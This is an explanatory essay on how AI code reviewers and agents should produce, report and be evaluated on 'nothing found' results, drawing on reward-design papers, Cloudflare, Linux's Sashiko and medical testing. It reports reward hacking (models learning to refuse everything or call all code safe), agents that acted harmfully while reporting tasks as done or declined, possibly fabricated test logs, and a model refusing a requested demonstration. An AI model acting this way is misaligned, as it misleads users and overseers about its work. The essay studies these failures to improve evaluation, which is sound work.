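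Small changes in the reward for answering "I don't know" can greatly change how often a model abstains. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), one small model almost never abstained on medical questions when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, but abstained on all of them when it was 0.3. Another model abstained on 41% with the same 0.3 reward.

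A rising training curve can hide the fact that a model is learning to refuse everything. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −9 and a refusal earns 0. A model that is right 80% of the time earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average if it answers every question, and 0 if it refuses them all. Ideally it would keep answering the questions it is at least 90% sure of. But *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) proves that under certain conditions it will drift towards refusing every question. Its average reward rises towards 0 as it does, so training appears to be going well.

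The drift toward not answering is hard to reverse because a model that rarely answers is rarely rewarded for a right answer. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but its corrective effect weakens at the same rate. In the experiments, a small language model took fewer than ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve. A larger one eventually recovered, though the researchers ran that test only once.

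Their solution is to make the model always answer and state its confidence c. It receives a reward of 1 − (Y − c)² for the stated confidence, where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a separate reward for a right answer. The average confidence reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the model's chance of being right. For example, a model with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.79 if it states 70% and 0.70 if it claims certainty. The developer applies a confidence threshold only when people use the model.

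The same approach should suit a model that looks for faults. The model could give a probability for each suspected fault, and each team could then apply OpenAI's formula with its own penalties for mistakes. But Che and colleagues tested the approach on question answering, so someone would still have to show that it works for reviews.

### Why a null finding needs its own value

The reward should score "nothing found" differently from "I don't know" because people act differently on the two replies. They look for someone else to check the work after an abstention, but release it after a null finding. If both replies earn 0 points, the model gets the same score whether it abstains, reports a correct null finding or reports a false one.

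The following rewards would keep them apart. The exact numbers are only an example.

| Reply | Faulty case | Clean case |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the real fault | +1 | |
| Reports a fault that isn't there | −1 | −1 |
| "I searched and found nothing" | −9 | +1 |
| "I can't tell" | 0 | 0 |

Let q be the chance that the case is faulty, given everything the model has seen. A null finding has an expected reward of (1 − q) − 9q, which is above zero when q is below 10%. If the model would name the right fault whenever there is one, reporting a fault has an expected reward of q − (1 − q), which is above zero when q is above 50%. Between 10% and 50%, "I can't tell" has the highest expected reward because it earns zero and the other two answers earn less than zero on average.

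Doctors have a similar middle range between their two thresholds, where they should order a test. A model that can open another file or run the code should do that before it abstains. The developer could therefore slightly penalize "I can't tell" when the model had an unused way of finding out, and reward it when the decisive fact is unavailable.

### Saying "nothing found" without looking

A reward for null findings can also teach a model to give them without searching. If 5% of the training cases are faulty, q is 5% before the model has read anything. Under the rewards in the table, replying "I searched and found nothing" to every case would earn 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5 points on average. This blind reply loses points on average only if the penalty for a miss is greater than the ratio of clean to faulty cases, which here is 19.

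Training on equal numbers of faulty and clean cases doesn't always prevent the problem. In *VULPO*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to find security flaws, using functions paired with their repaired versions. Under one reward, which credited the model for naming the right type of flaw or for saying that repaired code was safe, the model learned to call all the code safe.

Finding and naming a flaw is much harder than writing "safe". Suppose the model can't tell which version it has been given, and would name the right type of flaw in one out of five vulnerable functions. Calling everything safe then earns 0.5 points on average, and naming a type every time earns 0.1.

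A simpler reward, given for a correct yes-or-no verdict, also left the model worse than it was before this stage of training. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) attributes this to lucky guesses. The researchers checked 138 replies in which an untrained model had correctly called code vulnerable, and 88% named the wrong type of flaw. A reward for the verdict alone would have reinforced all 138. Training was more stable when the model also had to identify the root cause.

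*VULPO* gives a reward of −0.4 for a wrong verdict and 0.4 for a right one. If the verdict is right, the model can earn another 0.2 for pointing to the relevant code and 0.4 for explaining the cause. On repaired code, it gets this extra credit for explaining how the repair prevents the flaw. A correct "safe" verdict with no explanation therefore earns less than half as much as a fully justified one.

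Before any training, the model found the known flaw in about 9% of the vulnerable functions. The full method raised this to 28%, but the model also wrongly reported the flaw in 12% of the repaired functions, up from 5%. After training, its null findings were slightly more informative but still nearly worthless, because the flaw was present in 45% of the functions where the model did not report it, compared with 50% for a function picked at random.

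### Choosing between the remedies

Heavier penalties for misses are the easiest remedy to try. In *VULPO*, giving extra weight to vulnerable functions raised the share of pairs in which the model judged both versions correctly from 19.9% to 20.6%. Also giving extra weight to difficult cases raised it to 22.6%. But too much weight on the vulnerable functions made the results worse. A penalty alone also can't make the model search better, and the model can avoid it by reporting more faults everywhere.

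Rewarding a documented search gives the model a reason to look. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for explaining the cause, performance fell, and it fell further when they also removed the reward for locating the relevant code. But their method needs a known repair to compare with the explanation, and code that was never faulty has none. For such code, the developer could reward relevant searching, such as opening the files that call a function or testing its boundary values.

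The evidence for that search should come from the system's own log, because a model can write that it ran a test without running it. The credit should also be capped and depend on a correct verdict. Otherwise, the model may pad the log as the critique model padded its critiques. If another model judges the explanations, it needs testing too. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini wrongly approved 59 of 400 analyses, mostly because the type of flaw sounded right even though the reasoning was wrong. A stronger judge made one mistake.

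A little evidence suggests that a more systematic search can reduce both kinds of error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared ordinary reviewers with an agent that had to verify each proof step by step. The ordinary reviewers missed planted flaws and invented gaps in valid proofs. The agent found the flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and confirmed 8 of 11 valid ones, stopping at the other three because of unstated conventions. The test covered 21 proofs and involved no training, so it shows only that such a search is worth rewarding.

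Seeded faults, which the developer plants deliberately, discourage a system from reporting that nothing is wrong without looking. The developer knows where each fault is, and so can penalise a false null with confidence. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes coding agents whose reward partly depended on how well they verified code. When the researchers removed planted faults from the training, the share of problems the agents solved at the first attempt fell from 43.0% to 38.1%, a larger drop than from removing any other component.

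Planted faults can be too easy, though. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model created bugs for itself to fix. With a simple prompt, it mostly made superficial one-line changes, from which it learned little. The bugs were more useful when it removed larger pieces of code or drew on a project's past changes. A model that trains only on trivial bugs could learn to glance at each file and report that it found nothing.

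No experiment has compared all three remedies on the same model. Seeded faults seem the best place to start, because neither a penalty for misses nor credit for searching works well without cases whose answers are certain. The developer can then add credit for searching if the model still misses faults it could have found, and adjust the penalties last to reflect how much harm each kind of error does.

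During training, the developer should separately track how often the model reports "nothing found" on faulty cases and on clean cases. If both rates rise together, the model is probably learning to give that answer regardless of the case, even if its average reward is going up.

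## Running the check and writing up a null finding

People who use a trained model can prevent many of its errors by organising each check well. The simplest step is to tell the model that finding nothing is an acceptable result, which helped coding agents leave sound code alone. Cloudflare went further and built a system around Mythos Preview and other models to search its own code for security flaws.

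### Asking narrow questions

Cloudflare began by asking an ordinary coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a whole repository. The agent reported some, but Cloudflare estimates that one session on a repository of 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the places where a flaw could be. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and when it runs out of space, the software condenses the earlier text and may lose findings. If such a session ends with "no vulnerabilities found", that is almost no evidence that the repository is free of them, however well the model judged the code it read.

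In the new system, an agent first reads the repository and writes a guide to it, including where data from outsiders enters. Other agents then do narrow tasks, typically about fifty at a time. Each task is to check one part of the code for one kind of attack, such as whether an outsider could make a particular function run a command. Cloudflare found that models wander when given a broad request but work much more like a human researcher when given a narrow one. Narrow tasks should also produce better null findings, because "no outsider can make this function run a command" is specific enough for someone else to test.

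Models also tend to return to the kinds of attack that have already produced findings. To counter this, the agents flag areas they didn't cover thoroughly, and the system queues those areas for a second pass. But an agent won't flag an area it has misjudged as thoroughly covered. A list of which attacks the agents tried on which files would expose some of these gaps.

### Trying to disprove each finding

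The speculative bug reports that Cloudflare complained about usually contained words like "possibly" or "could in theory". Its system therefore passes each finding to a second agent, with a different prompt and model, which rereads the code and tries to prove the finding wrong. This agent can't report bugs of its own, so it can't add more doubtful findings. Cloudflare says this works far better than telling one agent to be careful.

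An agent that can only remove findings will sometimes remove real ones. Suppose the search produces 1,000 findings, of which 100 are real, and the second agent throws out 80% of the false ones and 10% of the real ones. That leaves 180 false findings and 90 real ones, so the share that are real rises from 10% to 33%. But ten real bugs are lost, and if one of them was the only bug in its file, that file now gets a false null. A sensible precaution is to keep the rejected findings on record, with the reason for each rejection.

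The agents that search for bugs can also write and run a small program that should trigger the suspected bug. If the program behaves as predicted, there is little doubt that the bug is real. If it doesn't, the agent revises its theory and tries again. A working demonstration saves a lot of time for whoever decides what to fix.

A failed demonstration is much weaker evidence, because some bugs appear only with rare timing or on particular hardware. The model also may not have tried. In one case, Mythos Preview found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a demonstration. The report should therefore list any suspected bug that hasn't been demonstrated as an open question, since leaving it out would make the null finding look stronger than it is.

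Cloudflare separately asks whether an attacker could reach each confirmed bug from outside. A "no" is also a null finding, but it can become false later. If another program starts to use the faulty code next month, outsiders may be able to reach a bug that was harmless before.

Cloudflare gives no error rates for these steps, so it is hard to say how much each one contributes. Its search over-reports, which suits a company with the resources to filter the results several times. A small team that copied the search without the filters would mostly get false positives.

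### What happened when an AI reviewed Linux patches

Noise has been a bigger problem for the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Since March 2026, an AI reviewer called Sashiko has been commenting on patches, or proposed changes to the kernel's code. Someone has to investigate every comment before dismissing it, and the maintainers, who decide which patches to accept, are already short of time.

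Nobody seems to know how often Sashiko is wrong. The news article *Sashiko* (2026) reports that at launch its developers put false positives "well within 20 percent range", based on limited manual checks, and described most of those as a grey zone. In *Stop false review statements*, an angry email to the kernel's mailing lists, Kozlowski (2026) guessed that 80% to 90% of the findings were false. Another maintainer, Guenter Roeck, replied that 80% to 90% of those he had seen were true.

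Some of the disagreement may come from whether people count reviews or comments. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) reports that the maintainer Andrew Morton cited a hit rate of about 60%, and that another maintainer, Lorenzo Stoakes, pointed out that this was per review, not per comment. Suppose Sashiko writes ten reviews with three comments each, and six of the reviews each find one real bug. Then 60% of the reviews are useful, but 24 of the 30 comments, or 80%, are false alarms.

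Better measurement would need patches known to be sound. *Re: Introduce Sashiko* (2026), a message on the kernel mailing list, quotes the project's own request for a "vetted set of officially perfect commits", which are clean cases.

In *False positive identification rate*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, iabervon (2026) worries that a convincing false alarm could not only waste a developer's time but also lead them to "fix" sound code and break it. Another reader thought this was overblown because they had never seen Sashiko firmly call something a bug and be wrong. In the mailing-list discussion, Laurent Pinchart said that replying to a junior human reviewer's false alarm doesn't waste the maintainer's time, because the reviewer learns from the reply, whereas the bot doesn't.

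The developers of ext4, a Linux file system, introduced Sashiko gradually. At first they sent its reviews only to the patch's author and the maintainer. Once they were satisfied that false alarms were rare enough, they decided to send the reviews to everyone on their mailing list. Other teams could use a similar trial period to count false alarms.

Sashiko's lead developer, Roman Gushchin, also described a fault that radiologists would recognise as satisfaction of search. He wrote that once a current model has spotted a memory leak, it can no longer look for other kinds of problem, such as errors in locking (the rules that stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once). Sashiko therefore reviews every patch several times from different angles. This is expensive because each patch uses an average of 3.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

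### The bot that signed off on patches

Kozlowski's email was about how Sashiko replied when it found nothing. It had started sending a "Reviewed-by" tag, which kernel developers use to vouch for a patch.

Gushchin had good reason to want some kind of reply. If Sashiko sent nothing, a maintainer had to check a website to learn whether it had found no problems or was still working. It might also have failed to run, usually because the patch didn't fit the current code. SeongJae Park, another developer, asked for notices of those failures too.

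But under the kernel's rules, "Reviewed-by" is a statement of opinion that a patch is appropriate and has no serious remaining problems. Kozlowski argued that a tool can't hold that opinion. Konstantin Ryabitsev added that people who put their names on a patch take responsibility for it, and that other software emails them when questions come up later. Nobody would read those emails if they went to the bot. Jonathan Corbet, who wrote the rule, said he had human reviewers in mind and suggested "Scanned-by" instead.

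Gushchin paused the tags and accepted senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman's proposal for a plain sentence along the lines of "Tool XXXX reports that all is good", with a link. This solves the responsibility problem, but "all is good" still claims too much. Gushchin said he wanted to tell people that Sashiko had completed its review and had no findings, which is more accurate.

The difference matters because Sashiko misses many bugs. In a test by its developers, it found 53% of 1,000 kernel bugs that people had since fixed. Suppose 10% of patches contain a bug. Even if Sashiko never raised a false alarm, its null finding would lower the chance of a bug only to about 5%. That is useful to know, but it doesn't justify saying "all is good".

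### What the report should contain

When reporting a null finding, the reviewer should first state what it examined, including the version of the code, and what it left out. It should also name the faults it looked for, because a search for security flaws is little evidence that a program adds up its totals correctly.

The reviewer next lists the signs they looked for and didn't find, which clinicians call pertinent negatives. For the woman with a history of migraine, a doctor who suspects a bleed might write "no sudden onset, no stiff neck, no loss of consciousness". A negative is pertinent only if the suspected disease would often produce the sign, so "no rash on the feet" wouldn't help rule out a bleed.

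We can calculate how much the absence of each sign lowers the odds of disease. If a sign appears in 60% of people with a disease and 5% of people without it, its absence multiplies the odds of disease by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. If the sign instead appears in 99% of people with the disease, its absence multiplies the odds by about 0.01, which nearly rules the disease out. A long list of absent signs can therefore be weaker evidence than one well-chosen test, especially if the signs tend to occur together.

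The report should also give the chance that the search would have caught each kind of fault it covered. Those figures should come from tests on known faults, not from a model's statement that it was thorough. The report should also say what would justify reconsidering the finding.

Patients rarely get this much detail about their tests. In the interview study *Blood tests in primary care* (2022), fewer than half of the patients thought they knew why they had been tested, and most heard only whether the results were normal. One objected, "I haven't got my results back, I've got a doctor's interpretation of my results."

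*Communicating blood test results in primary care* (Nankervis, Huntley and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 studies and found that patients particularly wanted to know what would happen next. Patients who looked up their results online and weren't sure whether they needed follow-up were more anxious than those who knew. This may be because anxious people are less sure of things, and most of the studies were of poor quality, but adding a line about what happens next takes little effort.

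### Safety-netting

General practitioners end most consultations without a definite diagnosis, so they often advise patients on when to come back, as some of the Irish paediatricians did with parents. Roger Neighbour named this practice safety-netting in 1987 and based it on three questions for the doctor: what should happen if the diagnosis is right, how would the doctor find out that it was wrong, and what would the doctor do then?

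*Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022) draws on 95 documents to explain what makes this advice effective. Doctors should explain their reasoning, including any decision to do nothing, and tell the patient which changes matter and how soon to expect them. Showing people a sign is clearer than describing it. For example, doctors can show parents how to press a glass tumbler against a rash to check for a sign of meningococcal disease. Doctors should give the advice whenever they are uncertain, even if the risk seems low.

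Leaving this advice out may be dangerous. Some patients whose cancer was diagnosed late said they had felt dismissed at earlier appointments, where the GP hadn't explained what else the symptom could be or what to do if it continued. They were recalling these appointments after learning they had cancer, so their accounts can't show how many delays better advice would have prevented.

The best trials involve sick children, most of whom have infections that clear up by themselves. Burvenich, Bos and colleagues (2024) combined 27 studies in *Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children*. Giving parents written advice reduced the odds of a return visit by about 26% compared with usual care. It may also have reduced antibiotic prescribing, though the researchers rated that evidence as very low certainty. Leaflets didn't clearly improve parents' knowledge, but videos, websites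 and spoken advice probably did.

Fewer return visits are good only if the children who needed to come back still did, and the main results don't cover that. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* (2019) notes a lack of evidence on whether safety-netting makes patients safer. A trial that withheld the advice from some patients might be unethical, because so many guidelines recommend it. The case for safety-netting therefore rests mostly on common sense. Doctors are sometimes wrong, and a patient who knows what to look for is more likely to find out in time.

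### Whether a normal result reassures people

Doctors often order tests to reassure patients who are very unlikely to be seriously ill. *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease* (Rolfe and Burton, 2013) combined 14 trials with 3,828 patients, most of whom had indigestion or back pain. Each trial randomly assigned patients either to a test, such as an X-ray or a camera examination of the stomach, or to care without an initial test.

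| Outcome after more than three months | Result, tested versus not tested | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about serious illness (odds ratio) | 0.87 | 0.55 to 1.39 |
| General anxiety (standard deviations) | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.28 |
| Symptoms persisting (odds ratio) | 0.99 | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| Further visits to a GP (odds ratio) | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.96 |

Rolfe and Burton conclude that tests do little to reassure patients, a null finding that is stronger for some outcomes than for others. The interval for symptoms is narrow, so a large effect is unlikely, but the interval for worry is wide enough to include a reduction in the odds of almost half. Many patients in the comparison groups also had a test later, which would make any benefit look smaller.

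After excluding two trials with very different results, the researchers found that tested patients made somewhat fewer repeat visits. Doctors would have to test about 16 people with indigestion, or 26 with back pain, to avoid one repeat visit.

Symptoms may partly explain why a normal result doesn't help more. In *Opening Pandora's box* (1996), a small study of heart scans, all ten patients who had come because of symptoms were still anxious about their hearts after a normal result. But *Psychological and Behavioral Impact of Participation in Ovarian Cancer Screening* (2017) describes 560 women without symptoms whose distress about ovarian cancer fell after a normal scan. The researchers first measured distress immediately before the scan, when worry was probably high, so some of the fall may just be relief that the scan was over. Still, someone with chest pain has pain left to explain after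 a normal scan, unlike the women who had no symptoms.

Explaining a normal result in advance may help, but the evidence conflicts. *An intervention to reassure patients about test results in rapid access chest pain clinic* (Hicks, Cocks and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier trial by Petrie and colleagues in New Zealand. A psychologist talked to some patients before their heart tests about what a normal result would mean. A month later, 69% of them were reassured, compared with 40% of those who only read a pamphlet.

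Hicks and colleagues then tried something similar with 120 patients in Manchester, using a nurse instead of a psychologist. After a month, the average reassurance score was 34.2 out of 50 with the talk and 33.7 with the pamphlet alone. Since everyone received the pamphlet, the trial couldn't show whether the pamphlet helped.

A developer whose program keeps crashing is in much the same position as the patient with chest pain. "No memory faults found" doesn't explain the crash, so the AI should say that the cause is still unknown and suggest where to look next. It shouldn't aim to reassure anyway, because people already put too much trust in clean reviews from AI, and a soothing report of a poor search would make that worse.

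### One review written two ways

Suppose an online shop adds a page where customers can download their invoices, and asks an AI reviewer whether the page could show one customer's invoices to another. If the reviewer finds no problem, the bare version of its report is "No issues found."

A full version might look like this, with invented details.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Found no way for a customer to get another customer's invoice. This review often misses faults that depend on timing. |
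| Examined | All 212 changed lines in version 4.1, and the two functions that call them |
| Not examined | The login system; the outside service that stores the files |
| Faults sought | Missing permission checks; access to files outside the invoice folder; mix-ups between simultaneous requests |
| Signs looked for and not found | Asked for customer B's invoice while logged in as customer A: the site refused. Asked without logging in: refused. Used a file name that points outside the folder: refused. Sent 200 pairs of simultaneous requests: every invoice went to the right customer. |
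| Chance of catching a fault | In tests on this shop's code, the same set-up caught 54 of 60 missing permission checks and 12 of 40 timing faults. It passed 90 of 100 sound versions. |
| Reopen if | Someone changes the login system, the shop introduces shared accounts, or a customer reports seeing a stranger's invoice |
| Follow-up | The accounts team checks the download log after one week for invoices that went to the wrong customer |

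With the first version, the shop must either trust the reviewer or redo the review. With the second, an engineer can repeat the request for customer B's invoice in about a minute. A manager who knows somebody rewrote the login system last week can see that the review didn't cover it and ask for another check before the page goes live.

The test results also show where the null finding is weak. Suppose 1 in 25 changes like this one has a missing permission check, and 1 in 25 has a timing fault. After this review, the chance of a missing permission check falls to about 1 in 220, but the chance of a timing fault falls only to about 1 in 32. The shop should use another method to look for timing faults. Both figures are probably optimistic, because planted faults tend to be easier to find than natural ones.

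The last two rows help if the system changes or the review turns out to be wrong. Without them, nobody would think to revisit the review when the shop introduces shared accounts a year later. If a customer does see another customer's invoice, the shop can use the record to find out whether the reviewer skipped the faulty code or examined it and missed the problem.

As with rewards for searching, the rows on what the model examined and tested should come from the system's own log. The figures on catching faults should come from whoever ran those tests, and the model can write the rest.

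The full version also takes longer to read, which matters to someone who receives dozens of them. Mauro Carvalho Chehab, another kernel maintainer, once got nine replies from Sashiko about one series of 13 patches and asked for a single short email instead. The shop could send its staff only the first row, which already includes the main weakness, and link to the rest.

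## Judging the quality of a null finding

The most useful fact in the shop's report on its invoice page is that the reviewer's set-up has caught 54 of 60 missing permission checks. To get figures like this, somebody has to test the reviewer on cases with known answers, or check what became of the cases it passed.

### Scoring matched pairs

Matched pairs stop a rubber stamp from scoring well if the tester gives credit only when the reviewer gets both versions right.

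*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this scoring to test whether AI agents know when not to act. It gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, with tools for jobs such as sending email or transferring money. The agent should go ahead with one version of each task, while the other version has a single change that gives it a reason to stop. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a temporary folder whose files turn out to be labelled "CRITICAL – DO NOT DELETE".

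An agent that always goes ahead or always declines gets half of the tasks right but scores zero, because it fails one version of every pair. If an agent ignores the content and goes ahead with probability p, it gets both versions right with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and the average was 45.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 effectively tied with it at 59.4%. Each model tried each task only once, and the margin of error is about 5.5 points. Developers have released stronger models since.

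The two leaders reached the same score in different ways. Gemini went ahead correctly in 90.5% of the tasks where it should have, but stopped in only 65.4% of those where it should have stopped. For Opus the figures were 76.5% and 79.0%. Someone choosing an agent to handle bank transfers would care about that difference, so testers should publish both rates along with the paired score.

The tasks were tidier than real work because every reason to stop existed before the agent began. In a real office, someone else may cancel the booking or lock the file while the agent is working.

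### Agents that act first and decline afterwards

Liu and colleagues also separated what the agents did from what they wrote. The table covers the versions in which the agent should have stopped.

| What the agent did | What it told the user | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Held back | Declined or asked a question | 59.9% |
| Held back | Neither declined nor asked | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | Presented the task as done | 19.7% |
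| Went ahead | Declined | 2.6% |

The last row covers only 115 runs but contains the most dangerous failures. In one task, a user asked to change a flight but gave contradictory instructions for the new booking. Seven models cancelled the old flight before pointing out the contradiction, which left the user with no flight. A judge who read only the final reply would have marked this as a correct refusal, so the researchers also had a program check the log of the agent's actions.

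The agents in the second row did no harm, but their users couldn't tell whether the agent had noticed the problem, given up or broken down. Liu and colleagues counted this silence as a failure, though FixedBench would have counted it as correct.

### Adapting the pairs to null findings

Half of these tasks call for an abstention, but none call for the reply "I searched and found nothing wrong". A test of null findings needs paired versions of each task, one with a fault and one without. The reviewer should name the fault in the first and report a null finding on the second. If the reviewer has enough information to decide, "I can't tell" should earn no credit on either. As with the cancelled flight, the tester should check the log, because a coding agent might rewrite a file and then report that nothing needed fixing.

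In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) used pairs of this kind to test 68 models on security flaws. The models saw one function (a short, named block of code) at a time, either with the flaw or after the repair. The table gives results for five models on the same 1,000 pairs. The last column, calculated from the others, shows what share of the functions each model cleared were flawed.

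| Model | Both right | Flagged both | Cleared both | Reversed | Flawed share of cleared functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 30% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 47% |

Half of the functions were flawed, so a null finding is worthless if the last column is 50%, and none of these models did much better. GPT-5.2's null findings were the most informative of the five, even though its paired score was nearly the lowest. It flagged almost everything, so the few functions it cleared were somewhat more likely to be sound. The paired score measures whether a model can tell the two versions apart, so a tester needs the four outcomes to judge how far to trust its null findings.

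The reversed pairs, where the model cleared the flawed version and flagged the repaired one, help detect guessing. A model that flagged functions at random would reverse pairs as often as it got them right. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed share from the "both right" share. After the subtraction, Opus 4.8 scores 15.8 points and the much smaller Qwen3-8B scores 9.5, although Qwen had the higher paired score. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference was too close to zero to rule out guessing.

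Random guessing would correctly judge both versions of the code, before and after the repair, in 25% of pairs, and 65 of the 68 models did worse than that. Most models gave both versions the same verdict far more often than independent guesses would. Their verdicts seem to have depended mostly on the code that the two versions shared and little on the repair.

More familiar scores, such as F1, hide this. F1 combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that are right. On a test with equal numbers of flawed and repaired functions, a model that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67 (*AEGIS*, 2026), although its false-alarm rate is 100%. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 in the table, at 0.672, which is only slightly higher.

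A rising paired score can also hide an increase in misses. *MetaVul* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly adjusted how its agents searched for flaws in order to raise the paired score. As the score rose, false alarms generally fell but misses increased. A team that relies on null findings should therefore track misses separately. *MetaVul* also measures how often a model that correctly flags a function identifies the right type of flaw and at least one of the right lines, which helps to exclude lucky guesses.

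The labels on these pairs are a serious weakness. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite earlier work that found 20% to 71% of labels were inaccurate in collections built from security fixes. Other researchers found that many functions are dangerous only because of how the rest of the program calls them. A reviewer that sees only one function can't know how it is called, so the honest reply may be "I can't tell". The low scores are partly due to the test, and a reviewer that could read the calling code might do considerably better.

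### Planting faults to see how many the check finds

A team can estimate how likely a check is to catch a fault by seeding its own material with known faults. Suppose it plants 40, runs the check in the usual way, and finds 34. The estimated sensitivity is 85%, but with only 40 faults the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 93%. Narrowing it to roughly 5 points on either side would take about 200 faults.

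The team also needs the specificity, which it can measure on clean cases, and an estimate of the prevalence. If the prevalence is π, the sensitivity s and the specificity c, the chance that an item is faulty after a null finding is

π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)c]

With a specificity of 95%, this gives the following results for the measured sensitivity and for the two ends of its interval.

| Prevalence | Sensitivity 71% | Sensitivity 85% | Sensitivity 93% |
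|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 40% | 16.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |

A team that moves its reviewer from mature code to a new project full of bugs should trust the reviewer's null findings less, even if the reviewer works just as well there.

The planted faults also allow a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. Suppose the check finds 17 real faults in the same material. If it finds real and planted faults equally often, with a sensitivity of 0.85, there were about 20 real faults (17 ÷ 0.85) and about 3 remain. Because the sensitivity is uncertain, the number remaining could be anywhere from about 1 to 7.

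But the check may find planted faults more often than real ones. People can only plant the kinds of faults they think of, and they usually change one spot, where the new line may look out of place. Many real faults come from two pieces of code that each look fine alone. The remaining real faults have also survived the author's tests and any earlier review, so most of the easy ones are gone, whereas nobody has yet looked for the planted ones. If the check finds 85% of planted faults but only half of the real ones, then at 10% prevalence the chance of a fault after a null finding is 5.5%, not 1.7%.

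Bugs from a project's history, which Sashiko's developers used, are a better source of test cases. A test built from them still somewhat overstates how well a model finds bugs, because it leaves out the ones nobody has found. A model's training data may also include an older bug and its fix, so recent bugs are preferable.

The team should report the result for each kind of fault, because a check that finds 85% of faults on average could still miss every fault of one kind. It should also plant the faults in a copy and list where they are, so that none of them reaches customers.

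### Test sets with too many faults

Sensitivity is supposed to describe the reviewer, not the mix of cases, but it can change with the test set. *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes* (Hardy, Flintham and colleagues, 2016) compared two kinds of test for radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes report on them. Three sets of images had a high share of abnormal images, as academic tests usually do, and three others matched the daily workload of a British hospital trust. Each of 18 radiographers read one randomly chosen set of each kind, without knowing how the researchers had put the sets together.

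On average, the radiographers missed 12.9% of abnormalities on the academic sets (87.1% sensitivity) and 21.5% on the everyday ones (78.5% sensitivity), while specificity was about the same. Someone who used the academic result to judge a normal report from daily work would underestimate the miss rate by two-fifths. The study was small, though, and the true gap could be anywhere from 0.4 to 16.8 percentage points.

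Hardy and colleagues attribute the gap to the high share of abnormal images. But if the radiographers had simply become more willing to report abnormalities, they should also have raised more false alarms on the academic sets, as van Geel's students did after practising on mostly abnormal X-rays. The similar specificity suggests another explanation, that the academic sets contained more obvious abnormalities. The study can't separate these explanations because the share of abnormal images and how obvious the abnormalities were may both have differed between the sets.

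Expecting more abnormalities can change how radiologists read images, even when the actual number stays the same. Health Imaging's *Abnormality prevalence expectation influences rad behavior during interpretation* describes an experiment in which Reed and colleagues showed 22 radiologists sets of 30 chest X-rays, each with 15 abnormal images. They told some to expect 9 abnormal images and others to expect 22. Radiologists who expected more abnormalities spent longer on the normal images. The researchers called the effect "small but real".

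Models can respond to similar cues, as DeepSeek did when Ulesov and colleagues told it that clean cases were common. A tester can remove some of these cues by starting a fresh session for each case and using the prompt people use in daily work. These steps don't solve the problem of faults that are too obvious.

A test set that fully matches daily work must be large when faults are rare. If 5% of real items are faulty, the team needs 800 items to include 40 faults. The team can use fewer items by collecting extra faults from everyday work, measuring sensitivity on those and specificity on everyday clean cases, and then putting the real prevalence into the formula. This works only if the reviewer behaves the same way when faults are common, so the team should run at least one smaller test at the everyday rate.

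### Rechecking a sample of null findings

A team can also check the null findings its reviewer has already given. Suppose it picks 300 at random, re-examines each case with a better method, and finds that every one was right. The error rate is probably low, but it might not be zero.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of 300 correct null findings in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper limit on the error rate. For any error-free sample of more than about 30, the limit is close to 3 divided by the sample size. *Missing data as data* credits this shortcut, the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Thirty correct null findings would give a limit of 10%, and 3,000 would give 0.1%. One false null among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

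The sample of cases the team rechecks must be random. If it includes only short or simple cases, the result is weak evidence about the long ones, where a reviewer is more likely to miss something.

The rule also assumes that the recheck would catch every false null. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a similar warning about drug trials that report no side effects, and recommends checking how thoroughly and for how long the trial looked for them. If the recheck catches only a share r of the false nulls, the upper limit becomes 3 ÷ (r × sample size).

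| Share of false nulls that the recheck would catch | Upper limit after 300 rechecks with no errors |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 0% | No limit |

Rerunning the same model may be close to the bottom row, because a second run would probably repeat most of the first run's misses, as Mahmud's repeated circuit reviews suggest. The recheck needs something the original review lacked, such as a specialist, a much longer test or a chance to run the code. The team can estimate r by planting faults in some of the rechecked cases, though planted faults may again make the recheck look better than it is.

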